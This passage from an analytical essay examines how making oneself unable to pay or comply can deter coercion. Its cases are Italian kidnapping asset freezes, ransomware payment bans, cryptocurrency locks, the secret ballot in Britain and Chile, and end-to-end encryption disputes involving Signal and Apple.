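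At most, then, the compulsory freeze helped reduce kidnappings from about ten a year to almost none. But some magistrates were already freezing assets in the 1980s, before the law required it, so freezes could also explain part of the earlier decline. Nobody seems to have compared districts where magistrates froze assets with districts where they didn't, which would be a much better test than comparing the years before and after the law.

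There are many rival explanations. The cocaine trade offered the ’Ndrangheta more money at less risk. Police got better at identifying kidnappers, who were easier to find because by the 1980s a few families in one part of Calabria were committing most of the kidnappings. Italy took prison privileges away from kidnappers who refused to cooperate. At Luino, in the north, armed officers killed a gang of four before it could carry out a planned abduction.

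Barbieri and Mete put most weight on politics. Casella's mother went to Calabria and sat in chains in a town square, and pictures of her filled the national press. The governing parties were already losing support, and kidnappings became an embarrassment they could no longer tolerate. Barbieri and Mete do not conclude that the ban directly affected the gangs' decisions, though Lesmes and Liska read them as suggesting it did. They call the law a weak explanation by itself and treat it as one part of a broader crackdown. They also point out that kidnappings were getting longer while the law was being prepared. Average captivity was 49 days in the 1970s, 99 in the 1980s and 74 in the 1990s.

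The freeze met only one of the four conditions for protection reasonably well. Families' inability to pay was visible after 1991, because professional kidnappers could hardly have missed a national law. But the inability often wasn't real, because money could still come from friends or the state. A gang that couldn't get at a family's property could also easily switch to another demand, such as whatever the victim could withdraw that day. And some kidnappers gained from more than the ransom. Killing a hostage brings in no ransom but can make the next threat more believable, and Barbieri and Mete describe gangs that used kidnapping to show who controlled a territory or to break a businessman who wouldn't work with them.

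We can learn even less from Colombia about whether bans work. It banned ransom payments in 1993, as kidnappings by the FARC guerrillas were starting to peak, but a high court soon struck the ban down. In 2011 the government threatened to stop multinational companies from doing business there if they paid ransoms for kidnapped employees. Lesmes and Liska say that such bans lead some families and companies to use private negotiators and keep quiet, so governments know less about the problem.

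### Bans on paying ransomware criminals

Ransomware is software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand money to unlock it or keep it private. North Carolina was the first US state to ban its public bodies from paying, and Florida followed in 2022. North Carolina's ban covers schools, unlike Florida's, according to StateScoop's *Time will tell if states’ ransomware payment bans curb threat*. Tennessee had also restricted payments by mid-2024, according to a survey of state laws by the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2024), which adds that North Carolina also forbids its public bodies to communicate with their attackers.

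Officials in North Carolina hoped that ruling out ransom payments would make attackers lose interest. They also told The Record and Government Technology that when payment isn't an option, nobody has to spend the first days of a crisis arguing about whether to pay, and everyone can get on with restoring services. This more modest benefit remains even if the number of attacks stays the same.

There is no good evidence so far that such bans reduce attacks. In *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments*, Daniel, Davis and colleagues (2024) say that attacks on governments that have forbidden themselves to pay have not clearly decreased. They co-chair the Ransomware Task Force, a group of security specialists from companies, non-profits and government, and want payments to stop eventually. Their memo gives no figures, though, and the lack of a clear decrease doesn't prove that the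 bans had no effect. There is also no good evidence that attackers moved from North Carolina to neighbouring states, as some lawmakers predicted.

A ban on paying ransoms may do so little against ransomware because of the order of events. A robber sees the sign on the pharmacy door before he draws his knife. Ransomware criminals often break in wherever they find a weakness, so they have already locked a town council's files by the time it can tell them that it isn't allowed to pay. In the earlier formula for the value of inability, qD − mH − L, q is the chance of an attack on a council that can pay, and m is the chance that an attacker does the harm anyway to one that can't. If attackers ignore the ban completely, m equals q and the value becomes q(D − H) − L, which is negative whenever refusing leaves the victim worse off than paying.

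*Why The North Carolina Ransomware Law Won't Help*, on the site ransomware.org, points out that attackers can also threaten to publish pupils' private records, or urge residents to press the council to pay so that services come back. Good backups let a school restore its files without paying, but they don't stop criminals from publishing records they have already copied.

A ban on ransom payments can even give criminals a new threat. In 2021 Bryan Vorndran, then head of the FBI's cyber division, told a Senate committee that if payment were illegal, criminals could blackmail victims for having paid, as Lawfare reported. A hospital that paid secretly would then have two secrets to protect and a strong reason not to call the police.

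### Britain's ban

Britain is about to try this on a larger scale. It already bans central government departments from paying ransoms, and in January 2025 the government consulted on extending the ban to the whole public sector and to operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment (accessible version)* (2025) argues that criminals decide where to put their effort partly by guessing who will pay, so the country should acquire a reputation for not paying. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the consultation drew 273 replies, and a majority supported a ban but views on exemptions were mixed.

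As of early December 2026 the ban isn't law. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), published on 3 December, confirms that the ban will cover schools, councils, hospitals and infrastructure operators, and that the government will put the measures into its National Security Bill. Medium and large private organisations will have to report attacks but may still pay. The government had planned to make other victims notify officials before paying, so that officials could block illegal payments. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, notes that the announcement doesn't mention this plan.

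Martin also reports that the government will tell organisations privately whether they count as critical infrastructure but won't publish the list, for security reasons. This could undermine the ban. When he asked how it would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, a spokesperson didn't respond. Anyone can recognise a school or a hospital, but attackers won't know that a private company running an obscure part of the electricity network is forbidden to pay. However, a public list would also tell hostile states what to attack.

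Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, doubts that even a published list would get attackers' attention. In RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), he says that most cybercriminals are opportunists who don't choose their victims carefully, and that it would probably take a full ban to make them take notice. This is plausible, because an attacker who hits thousands of networks has little reason to study British law if most of his British victims can still pay. A full ban would be easier for him to learn about, but it would also leave far more businesses unable to buy back their data after an attack.

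It will be hard to tell whether the British ban has worked. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, received 132 reports of ransomware incidents in the last quarter of 2022, 511 in the second quarter of 2023 and 211 in the quarter after that. In the first nine months of 2024 it received 600, a third fewer than in the same months of 2023, without any new ban. A similar fall in the year after the law takes effect would not be enough to show that the ban caused it. Mandatory reporting will also raise the count by including attacks that victims would previously have kept quiet about. A better test would compare hospitals and councils with similar private organisations that can still pay, using reports collected in the same way before and after the ban.

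### The victim who has already been attacked

The main objection to all these bans is that they sacrifice current victims. Once kidnappers have taken your daughter, or criminals have locked a hospital's records, the ban comes too late to protect you and takes away what may be your best way out. Any benefit goes to people the criminals will now leave alone, who will never know they were spared. Block and Tinsley, two economists whose 2008 article Detotto and colleagues discuss, argue that such laws punish the victim instead of the criminal. Alessandra Montalbano, who has written extensively about the Italian kidnappings, argues more harshly that the state made hostages expendable to defend itself.

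The reply is that future victims are just as real, and paying helps to create them. A study of terrorist hostage-taking by Brandt and Sandler, cited by Detotto and colleagues, estimates that each concession leads to two or three further abductions. If anything like that held for ransomware, a council that paid to rescue its own services would prompt attacks on several others. But terrorists who seize hostages watch closely how governments respond, and an opportunistic hacker probably doesn't track which English district councils have paid.

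The same formula shows how large the deterrent effect has to be. Let D now be everything that an attack costs a victim who pays, including the ransom and any remaining damage, and H what it costs one who doesn't. If a ban prevents a fraction f of attacks, then m is (1 − f)q. Leaving aside L, the ban is worthwhile on average only if

f > 1 − D/H

Suppose an attack costs £1 million if the victim pays and £3 million if not. A ban on paying then reduces total losses only if it prevents more than two-thirds of attacks. If better backups and outside help cut the cost of not paying to £1.5 million, the ban needs to prevent only more than a third. The formula counts the ransom only as lost money and ignores what the criminals do with it, so it somewhat understates the case for bans.

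Some evidence suggests that the two costs are closer than in this example. The Home Office cites industry research from 2023 in which the average attack cost $5.06 million for organisations that paid the ransom, not counting the ransom itself, and $5.17 million for those that didn't. If the two groups were otherwise alike, anyone who paid more than about $110,000 would have done better to refuse, and a ban would be worthwhile even if it deterred nobody. But victims choose whether to pay, and those who do may be the ones with the worst damage and no backups. They might have lost far more by refusing, so we can't tell from the averages what would happen to them under a ban.

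An economic comparison of ransoms and repair bills leaves out most of the losses to patients. After the 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs pathology services for hospitals in London, two hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures by late September. The patients had no say in how well Synnovis protected its systems. When an attack on a hospital lasts two weeks longer because the hospital can't pay, patients like these are the immediate victims.

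This also makes a ban difficult to maintain. A government that lets hospitals apply for exceptions will face pressure to grant them when patients are at risk. Daniel and colleagues warn that attackers would then target organisations with exceptions, and that some criminals might deliberately test a government by attacking a service whose loss it can't tolerate. Either tactic would be like a robber asking for the manager who has the override code. A ban with no exceptions avoids this problem but may drive payments underground.

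Daniel and colleagues propose 16 steps to take before any ban, including minimum security standards for critical services, more disruption of criminal groups, and a public fund to help victims recover. They expect these steps to take several years. Even then they treat a ban as optional, because it might no longer be necessary if fewer victims needed to pay. This is the most convincing answer to the objection, because it reduces H first, so a ban would then be less of a burden on the people it left without a way out. But the fund would reduce the total loss only if it got services running sooner, since compensating a council just moves the loss to taxpayers.

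Britain is offering some of this help, including £90 million for small and medium-sized businesses to defend themselves and respond to attacks, though that money is mostly for organisations the ban doesn't cover. In the United States, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Ransomware Task Force at 5 Years* (2026) describes limits on ransom payments as still underdeveloped, and warns that the country's emergency fund for responding to cyberattacks may be at risk.

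### Cryptocurrency holders who can't prove that they can't pay

A person who keeps cryptocurrency usually controls it with a secret key, and whoever has the key can send the coins anywhere within minutes. No bank can reverse the transfer. This makes a wealthy holder an attractive target for kidnappers, who don't need to collect cash in person. In January 2025, kidnappers in France abducted David Balland, a co-founder of the crypto-wallet company Ledger, and his partner. They cut off one of his fingers and sent a ransom demand to another of the company's founders. Police freed the couple within days. That May, another gang in Paris seized the father of a man who had made his money in cryptocurrency, and also cut off one of his fingers.

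Cryptocurrency holders can make themselves unable to pay on the spot. They can put the coins in a vault that releases them only after a delay, such as two days, or use a wallet that needs signatures from two separate keys and leave the second key with somebody else. But kidnappers can't see these arrangements, and they have no reason to believe a victim who describes them, because someone with full access to the money would say the same thing.

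Suppose that 20% of holders have locked their coins in this way. All of them say so when kidnappers threaten them, and three-quarters of the other 80% falsely say the same. Out of every 100 victims, 20 truthfully say they are locked out and 60 lie, so a kidnapper who hears the claim should think it only 25% likely to be true. If he is ruthless, he will use violence to find out. If half of the remaining liars give in each hour, the claim of a victim who still hasn't given in is 40% likely to be true after one hour, 57% after two and 73% after three. The victims who were telling the truth suffer longest, because they have to outlast the liars.

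Showing the kidnapper the locked wallet gives the victim only limited protection. Some kinds of wallet publicly record how many signatures they need, so the victim could prove that those coins are out of reach, but he can't prove that he has no others. Many wallets let their owners hide a second balance behind an extra password and show robbers a small decoy balance. The decoy may satisfy a thief who doesn't know about this feature, but a thief who does will doubt every empty wallet he sees, even if the owner is hiding nothing.

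Kidnappers can also change their demands. If a second person has to sign, they can threaten the victim and send the demand to that person, who is then in the position of an Italian family. If the coins are only delayed, the kidnappers can wait. They are much safer in a rented house than a robber is in a pharmacy, so a two-day delay may turn a one-hour robbery into a two-day kidnapping. The delay still gives the police time to search, but the victim spends that time as a hostage. A better lock would be one that pressure on the holder or their friends cannot open quickly, such as a second key held by an institution that insists on seeing the holder in person and alone.

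The obvious remedy is to let criminals know about the lock in advance. If most wealthy holders used such locks and everyone knew it, kidnappers would expect to leave with nothing, and even holders without a lock would be safer. Until that happens, each holder has to advertise individually, and a person who announces that their coins need two signatures also reveals that they have coins. Pharmacies can put a sign on the door without this problem because everyone already knows they stock opioids.

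## The secret ballot

A kidnapped cryptocurrency holder suffers because he can't convince anyone that he is unable to pay. Voters don't have this problem when everybody knows that the law makes them all unable to prove how they voted. Before Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872, tenants feared eviction if they voted against their landlord's wishes, and small shopkeepers feared losing their bigger customers, according to Rennard's House of Lords speech *Ballot Secrecy Bill*.

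Suppose a landlord orders a tenant to vote for his candidate. If the tenant thinks only about the consequences for himself, he obeys when

(a − b)E > v

where

- a is the chance that the landlord evicts him if he votes the other way,
- b is the chance that the landlord evicts him even if he obeys,
- E is what eviction would cost him, and
- v is how much he values voting as he likes.

Say E is 1,000 and v is 50. If the tenant has to vote aloud in front of the landlord's agent, a might be 90% and b zero, so disobeying carries an expected loss of 900 and he obeys. If the landlord can't tell how he voted, a and b are equal and the left side is zero. As Schelling put it, any punishment would then be unrelated to the vote. The landlord can still evict the tenant, and the tenant may be just as afraid of him, but neither that fear nor a bribe gives him a reason to vote either way.

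With these numbers, the formula also implies that the secrecy must be nearly complete. The tenant still obeys if disobeying raises the chance of eviction by more than five percentage points, which might happen if the landlord uses gossip to guess how the tenant voted.

### Why voters must not be free to waive it

*An Introduction to Special Issue* (Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq, 2016) quotes the political scientist Stein Rokkan, who distinguished two meanings of ballot secrecy. It can let a voter hide his choice from others, or it can stop him from proving his choice to them even if he wants to. A threatened voter needs the second kind, though most people think of the first.

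Suppose the law lets voters keep their ballots secret but doesn't require it. A landlord asks his tenants to show him their ballots and says he will assume that anyone who refuses voted against him. Most tenants who voted as he wanted show theirs, to be safe. The ones who refuse are then mostly his opponents, along with a few supporters who like their privacy. Those supporters know he will take them for opponents, so they show their ballots too. In the end only his opponents refuse, so refusing reveals how they voted.

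If nobody can show a ballot, the landlord learns nothing when a tenant doesn't show him one. So the law has to stop even his willing supporters from proving their votes, because their proof would expose their neighbours.

In 1872 the House of Lords amended the government's Ballot Bill to make secrecy optional, and the Duke of Richmond, who led the Conservatives there, wanted to insist on the change. According to The Spectator's *News of the Week* of 13 July 1872, the Duke of Northumberland objected that optional secrecy would lead to coercion by mobs, and sided with the government, which won by 157 votes to 138. His argument probably wasn't decisive, since PoliticsHome's *Secrets of the ballot box* says the Conservatives backed down to avoid a constitutional crisis.

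Northumberland was right to worry about mobs, because a crowd of workmates can demand to see a ballot just as a landlord can. Wigmore, in *The Australian Ballot System as Embodied in the Legislation of Various Countries* (1889), quotes an Australian visitor to Boston who said that English workingmen cheered at Radical meetings and then quietly voted Conservative. This is only an anecdote, and the book favoured the reform.

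Compulsory secrecy takes away a freedom, and people objected to it for that reason. In 1851, Massachusetts required its officials to supply voters with envelopes for their ballots. One critic called voting with a sealed bag "an act of despotism", and the state later repealed the requirement, according to the Massachusetts Secretary of State. John Stuart Mill had a more serious objection. He thought a voter has a duty to consider the public interest, and should therefore vote where the public can see and criticise him. This argument is most persuasive for voters whom nobody can punish, and less so for a tenant, because the public watching him included a landlord who could punish him for his vote.

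### The Chilean reform of 1958

Until 1958, each Chilean party printed its own ballot papers, and a voter had to ask for the one he wanted. Landowners often gave their workers the paper of the party they favoured and took them to the polls. The most exposed workers were the inquilinos, who lived on the estate under long-term and often hereditary arrangements. They were free to leave, but life outside was usually worse. On 31 May 1958, a law replaced the parties' papers with a single official ballot that listed all of them.

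*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson 2006, a working paper published as a journal article in 2008) explains why landlords controlled these votes more cheaply than parties could. An employer who can't watch his workers all day may pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they have something to lose if he catches them slacking. He can then demand their votes too, at little extra cost, whereas a party would have to pay the full price of each vote.

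Baland and Robinson tested whether the new ballot ended this control by comparing the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. They split the municipalities by the ratio of inquilinos to registered voters.

| Right-wing share of the vote | 1957 | 1965 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipalities with fewer inquilinos | 32.1% | 15.9% | −16.2 |
| Municipalities with more inquilinos | 49.1% | 18.8% | −30.3 |

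The right lost votes everywhere, but it lost 14 points more in municipalities with more inquilinos, and the gap between these municipalities and the rest shrank from 17 points to 3. Baland and Robinson also ran regressions that allow for permanent differences between municipalities. In 1957, one standard deviation more inquilinos was associated with about 6 more points for the right, but this link had vanished by 1965. Other farm workers showed no such leaning to the right in 1957, so it seems to have come from dependence on a landlord rather than rural conservatism.

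I find this convincing evidence that landlords had controlled votes, but a less convincing measure of the ballot's own effect. The electorate grew between the two elections, and the Christian Democrats, who appealed to rural voters, went from a minor party to a leading one. The estimates get weaker, and some lose significance, when each province is allowed its own trend. The effect was also smaller and less certain in 1961, the first parliamentary election after the reform. Baland and Robinson expected a delay because politics takes time to adjust. But if landlords could no longer see how people voted, their threats should have lost force at the first secret election. Perhaps inquilinos took a while to trust the new ballot, or perhaps many of them stopped voting for the right only when another party sought their votes.

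The price of land gives a different kind of evidence. If owning an estate meant controlling votes, which a landlord could trade for favours or a seat in Congress, then buyers should have paid extra for it, and the price should have dropped when the control ended. Baland and Robinson (2011), in *The Political Value of Land*, collected 1,117 newspaper advertisements for farms of more than 50 hectares between August 1956 and December 1960. After adjusting for inflation, the average asking price fell by 36% after the reform, from 171,000 to 109,000 pesos a hectare. It fell most in provinces with many inquilinos. From this pattern they estimate that political control had made up about 25% of the value of Chilean land. (They read a change in logarithms as a percentage, and converting it properly gives about 22%.)

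That figure is uncertain. Sellers don't always get what they ask, and Baland and Robinson had only yearly price indices to correct for very high inflation. They also tried to value votes directly from what parties had paid for them around 1915, which put the inquilinos' own votes at only 4–13% of a large farm's value. To reach 25%, they have to assume that the landlord also controlled the votes of wives or other employees, which is plausible but hard to check.

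Baland and Robinson argue that fear of a left-wing government taking land doesn't explain the fall in land prices, because share prices rose slightly after the 1958 presidential election, which a Conservative won, and landowners didn't seriously fear expropriation until 1967. Land prices may also have fallen because people who had bought land as protection against inflation sold it once inflation eased. This is harder to rule out, though it wouldn't obviously explain why land prices fell most in the inquilino provinces.

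*The Secret Ballot, Landholding Inequality, and Popular Support for Suffrage Extension*, by Emmenegger and Thoma, studies four Swiss referendums between 1866 and 1877 on giving the vote to the same excluded groups. Places where a few people owned most of the land were less willing to extend the vote, but this link became significantly weaker after Switzerland introduced the secret ballot in 1872. New parties are a less plausible explanation here than in Chile because Swiss voters faced much the same question before and after the change, although opinions may have changed over the 11 years. A majority still voted no each time.

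### How the protection fails

A landlord or party that can't check how somebody voted may demand something it can check, such as whether they turned up. Kam (2016), in *The Secret Ballot and the Market for Votes at 19th-Century British Elections*, studied bribes and campaign spending at more than 500 elections. As Teorell and colleagues summarise his results, the price of a bribe fell by half after 1872, but candidates spent a larger share of their money on getting likely supporters to the polls and on free food and drink. Parties can also pay opponents to stay at home. In the model in *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot*, the best strategy under secrecy is to pay some people to vote and others to stay at home, and more of the electorate ends up acting against its real preference than under open voting. Chile had partly prevented such demands about turnout, because voting was compulsory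 for anyone who had registered.

With a phone, a voter can once again sell her vote, because a photograph of her marked ballot can prove how she voted. Somebody can also order her to take the photograph. A ban on these photographs is difficult to enforce because the screen that hides her ballot also hides her phone. It helps if she can photograph one ballot, say she has spoiled it, and ask for another, since the photograph then doesn't prove how she voted. But a threatener could insist on a video that runs until she has cast her ballot.

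When someone votes by post or online, a husband, employer or party worker can stand beside her while she fills in the form. One remedy is to let her vote again later and count only her last vote. A threatener would then have to keep watching until the polls closed to be sure how she voted.

Secrecy also fails if voters don't believe in it. In the earlier cases the threatener had to know about the protection, as a robber has to know about the time lock. Here the voter has to know too, or she may obey a landlord who falsely claims he can find out how she voted. In a 2003 survey that Teorell and colleagues cite, 37% of Argentine voters thought party operatives could discover how somebody had voted. Argentina's ballot had been nominally secret since 1912, but the parties still printed the ballot papers. Some people also keep a bargain that nobody can enforce. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Vote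 Buying* (2023) points out that voters who have taken money may feel they owe the buyer their vote.

A threatener can also punish a whole district based on its published vote total. *Buying votes with imperfect local knowledge and a secret ballot* models a broker who keeps paying voters only if her candidate reaches a set number of votes. She needs results for small groups, but doesn't need to see individual ballots.

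A threat to punish a whole group works better on a small group, because each person's vote is more likely to decide whether the group is punished. Suppose a politician will cancel a village's new road unless he wins a majority there, and every other villager is equally likely to vote either way. One person's vote decides the result about 25% of the time with 11 voters, but about 2.5% of the time with 1,001. If each villager values the road at 1,000 and voting freely at 50, everyone in the small village has reason to obey, but nobody in the large one does. Officials can therefore protect small villages by mixing ballots from several villages before counting them.

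### Weak voters and a strong state

The inquilinos could not have protected themselves individually. A worker who found a way to hide his ballot would have looked like an opponent, and his landlord could have expelled him. He had no comparable job to go to and no way to retaliate. Secrecy protected the workers only because the state imposed it on everyone, including people who would happily have shown or sold their votes.

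The state also had to be stronger than the landlords. Baland and Robinson note that Chile could enforce its reform because its central government was much more effective than those of other Latin American countries. The government also needed a reason to act. Baland and Robinson suspect that President Carlos Ibáñez, a former dictator who had returned to office as a populist, backed the secret ballot to disrupt the established parties, though historians seem to have paid little attention to his motives.

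Italy's ransom law was also compulsory, but it required a sacrifice from a hostage's family for the sake of future victims, while the secret ballot helped the threatened voter himself at the next election. The secret ballot was also harder to get around. An Italian family could get the ransom from a friend with cash, but once a Chilean voter's ballot was in the box, he couldn't prove to his landlord how he had voted, even if he wanted to.

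The landlords remained much stronger than their workers in every other respect. They could still evict a man for joining a protest or helping to organise a union, because they could see him do it. The ballot made only one demand useless, that workers vote as they were told. It worked because a landlord who evicted people at random would gain nothing and lose trained workers.

Voters also depended on the state to run the system fairly. In Britain, illiterate voters could tell a polling clerk their choice, often with party agents listening. In Brazil, the official ballot introduced in 1955 led to more blank and invalid votes, presumably because many people couldn't read it. And under Britain's 1872 act, a court hearing a disputed election could match a ballot to the voter who cast it. A landlord couldn't do that, but the arrangement would not protect voters if the state itself threatened them.

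## Technology companies that cannot read their users' data

The secret ballot protects voters from landlords because a state enforces it. Some technology companies have tied their own hands in a similar way, by encrypting users' data so that the companies can't read it, but many of the demands they face come from states. Unlike a landlord or a robber, a state can outlaw a company's encryption or order the company to build a new tool.

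### How a company locks itself out

Most online services encrypt their customers' data but keep the keys, so they can decrypt a customer's files if a court orders them to hand those files over. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices have the keys, so the company can hand over only the scrambled data it carries or stores.

Two phones can agree on a key through a company that sees everything they send. In a toy example, Ana's phone secretly picks the number 7 and Ben's picks 3. Each phone raises 5 to the power of its secret number, divides by 23 and sends the other phone the remainder, so Ana's sends 17 and Ben's sends 10. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and again takes the remainder after dividing by 23. Ana's phone does this with 10⁷ and Ben's with 17³, and both get 14, which becomes their key. The company has seen 17 and 10, but neither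 secret. With numbers this small it could find the secrets by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers so large that no existing computer could do so.

The company still writes the app and gives each phone the other's encryption key. It could cheat by sending Ana's phone a key of its own and passing it off as Ben's, which is why many apps let users compare codes to check. So a company that can't read messages now may still be able to change its software and start reading them.

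End-to-end encryption is strategic inability to the extent that a company adopts it so that others will stop demanding data, or get nothing if they keep demanding it. Companies also have an ordinary reason to use it, since a thief who breaks into their servers gets only scrambled data. It also has a drawback (L in the earlier formula), because the company can't recover the data of users who lose their keys.

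### What Signal handed over

Signal is a messaging app that encrypts everything end to end. Signal's *Government Requests* page lists eight demands for user data that it has published since 2016. In the first, a prosecutor in Virginia wanted email addresses, history logs, browser cookie data and other information linked to two phone numbers, as Fortune (2016) reported. Signal's developer could supply only the dates when one of the numbers had registered and was last used, because it didn't keep the information the prosecutor wanted. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented the developer, stressed in a statement quoted in Graham Cluley's *This is how little Signal knows about its privacy-loving users* that the developer had complied with the subpoena.

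Five years later, a grand jury in California sought names, addresses and correspondence, and Signal (2021) again produced only the times when accounts were created and last connected. In a subpoena that Signal (2026) published in March, prosecutors in Washington, DC, asked for only those two times, for 37 phone numbers. Seven of the numbers had no account, and Signal had nothing from the relevant period for another 24, so it produced data for six.

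Some prosecutors still ask Signal for records it doesn't keep. In October 2026, prosecutors at the same court demanded all the account information for four phone numbers. Their standard instructions also covered images of cheques and deposit slips, and Signal concluded that the instructions had been written for banks, according to the Chinese edition of *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (2026). Three of the numbers had no account. For the fourth, Signal gave the time the account was created but only the date it last connected, because it doesn't record the hour.

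Prosecutors still ask Signal for data it cannot provide, because a subpoena takes very little effort to send. But an unsuccessful request does Signal little harm beyond taking up some of its lawyers' time. In the earlier formula, m is therefore high and H is low, so the inability is still well worth having. It also helps that a subpoena generally reaches only records a company already has and doesn't oblige it to start collecting more.

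Signal can also show that it is locked out much more easily than a kidnapped cryptocurrency holder can. It publishes its code, and in November 2026 Google DeepMind released computer-checked proofs that the code protects one-to-one chats even from an attacker who controls Signal's servers. The proofs don't cover group chats or the generation of keys. Messages are also still exposed if investigators unlock a seized phone or persuade the other person in the chat to show them the messages.

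### Apple and the FBI

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police the same day. The FBI recovered an iPhone that Farook's employer, the county, had given him for work. The FBI had a warrant and the county's permission to search the phone, but it did not have the passcode.

Until 2014, Apple could extract data from locked iPhones for the police, and often did. Its newer software encrypted the data with a key that depended on the user's passcode, which Apple didn't know. After the 2015 San Bernardino attack, Apple could still give the FBI the iCloud backups of an attacker's iPhone, because it held the keys to those, but the latest backup was made more than six weeks before the attack.

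Without limits on guessing, the FBI could have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in under 15 minutes, because an iPhone of that type takes about 80 milliseconds to check each one. But the phone's software added longer and longer delays after wrong guesses, and it might erase everything after the tenth. On 16 February 2016, magistrate judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to supply software that would switch off the erasure, remove the added delays and let the FBI enter guesses electronically.

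Apple couldn't decrypt the phone, so the government demanded that it write new system software to help the FBI get in. An iPhone accepts such software only if Apple has signed it with a secret key, so nobody else could easily supply it. Like the pharmacy manager with an override code, Apple still had a way in, though it would have had to build it first. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks.

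The order allowed Apple to keep the software on its premises and make it work on this phone alone. Apple replied that other prosecutors would soon want the same help, and the Manhattan district attorney said he had 175 iPhones he couldn't open. The legal argument was about the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. On 29 February, a judge in New York refused to use the act to make Apple unlock an older iPhone in a drugs case, but his ruling didn't bind Pym.

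The day before the hearing in California, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had offered a way into the phone. A week later it said that it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said the government had paid $900,000 to get in. The New York case ended before an appeal ruling, after someone gave investigators the passcode. So no higher court decided whether the government can make a company write software to defeat its own security.

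The FBI's own ignorance also mattered, because its case against Apple was stronger if only Apple could help. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found no evidence that the FBI had misled the court about its abilities. But one senior official had worried that a unit chief didn't want to find a technical solution, and the chief was unhappy when an outside company's solution ended the case.

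### Britain's order to Apple

In late 2022 Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most of what people keep in iCloud, including the backups that Apple had been able to give the FBI. This removed one of the easiest alternatives to unlocking a phone.

British law gives the government a more direct power than the All Writs Act does. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which obliges it to maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that this can include being able to remove encryption that the company itself applied. The company can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears cases about surveillance. It needs the home secretary's permission to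 reveal that the notice exists.

The Washington Post reported on 7 February 2025 that Apple had received such a notice in January, demanding a general ability to read fully encrypted material from users anywhere in the world. Two weeks later, Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain. Apple told customers they would lose end-to-end encryption for ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes. Another 15 kinds, such as passwords and health data, stayed end-to-end encrypted, as did Apple's messaging and video calls. People in Britain who already had ADP would have to turn it off themselves, because Apple couldn't do it for them.

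The American government objected. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wrote that making Apple create a "backdoor" to Americans' data would clearly violate their privacy and expose them to foreign hackers. After meeting the British prime minister, President Trump told an interviewer that this was the kind of thing you hear about with China. Both statements appear in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), the first public ruling on Apple's appeal. The Home Office had wanted the tribunal to keep even the appeal's existence secret, but the judges refused.

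In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But on 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time for British users only. Apple's first appeal ended because of what the tribunal called a change of circumstances. *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, by the campaign group Privacy International, dates this to shortly after the Financial Times report. Privacy International's own case, brought with the civil liberties group Liberty and two individuals, continued. Apple brought a new claim in July 2026.

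The government still refused to say whether any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), confirmed that Apple has been given one. The home secretary had objected that even this would damage national security. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that the government had authorised the press briefings behind some of the news reports, so confirming the notice would tell hostile actors little new. They agreed that publishing its contents would do damage.

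They haven't yet decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple questions whether the act lets the government regulate the security services a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than it needs to. New users in Britain can't turn on ADP. Existing users still had it in late November, and Apple hadn't set a deadline for them to give it up.

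It is hard to say who has won so far. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thinks Apple effectively complied by withdrawing ADP in Britain, since Apple can now read the data of anyone there who would otherwise have turned it on. But Apple says it has never built a backdoor and never will, and people elsewhere can still use ADP. If the newspapers are right about the two notices, American users kept their protection because their government was strong enough to make Britain retreat. Apple's inability to read their data wouldn't have been enough to protect them by itself.

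### The case for access and the case for encryption

The British government argues that a judge can already authorise the police to search a criminal's home, car or post, and that online data should be no different. It also says that a notice doesn't by itself give anyone access to data, and that elected governments and independent judges, not companies, should make decisions about public safety. Police say that end-to-end encryption hampers their work on serious crimes such as child sexual abuse. ADP dates only from 2022, so in asking Apple to keep the ability it had before then, Britain was trying to preserve a power that police had used for years.

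The security argument is that others could also use any access built for the police. Searching one house doesn't weaken the locks on every other house, but a company that can decrypt any account must keep keys that a hacker, a corrupt employee or another government could use. In 2024, for example, American officials reported that Chinese government hackers had broken into several telephone companies and copied some information subject to court-ordered requests. A company that can decrypt data for Britain also can't tell a more repressive government that it is unable to.

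Both arguments have gaps. Apple already keeps the keys to many customers' backups, because ADP is off unless the customer turns it on, so the notice doesn't create a new kind of risk. But it takes protection away from the people who chose to turn ADP on, who will include journalists and dissidents as well as criminals. Knowing how many British investigations ADP had blocked before Apple withdrew it would help in weighing the arguments, but so much of the evidence is secret that outsiders may never learn the number.

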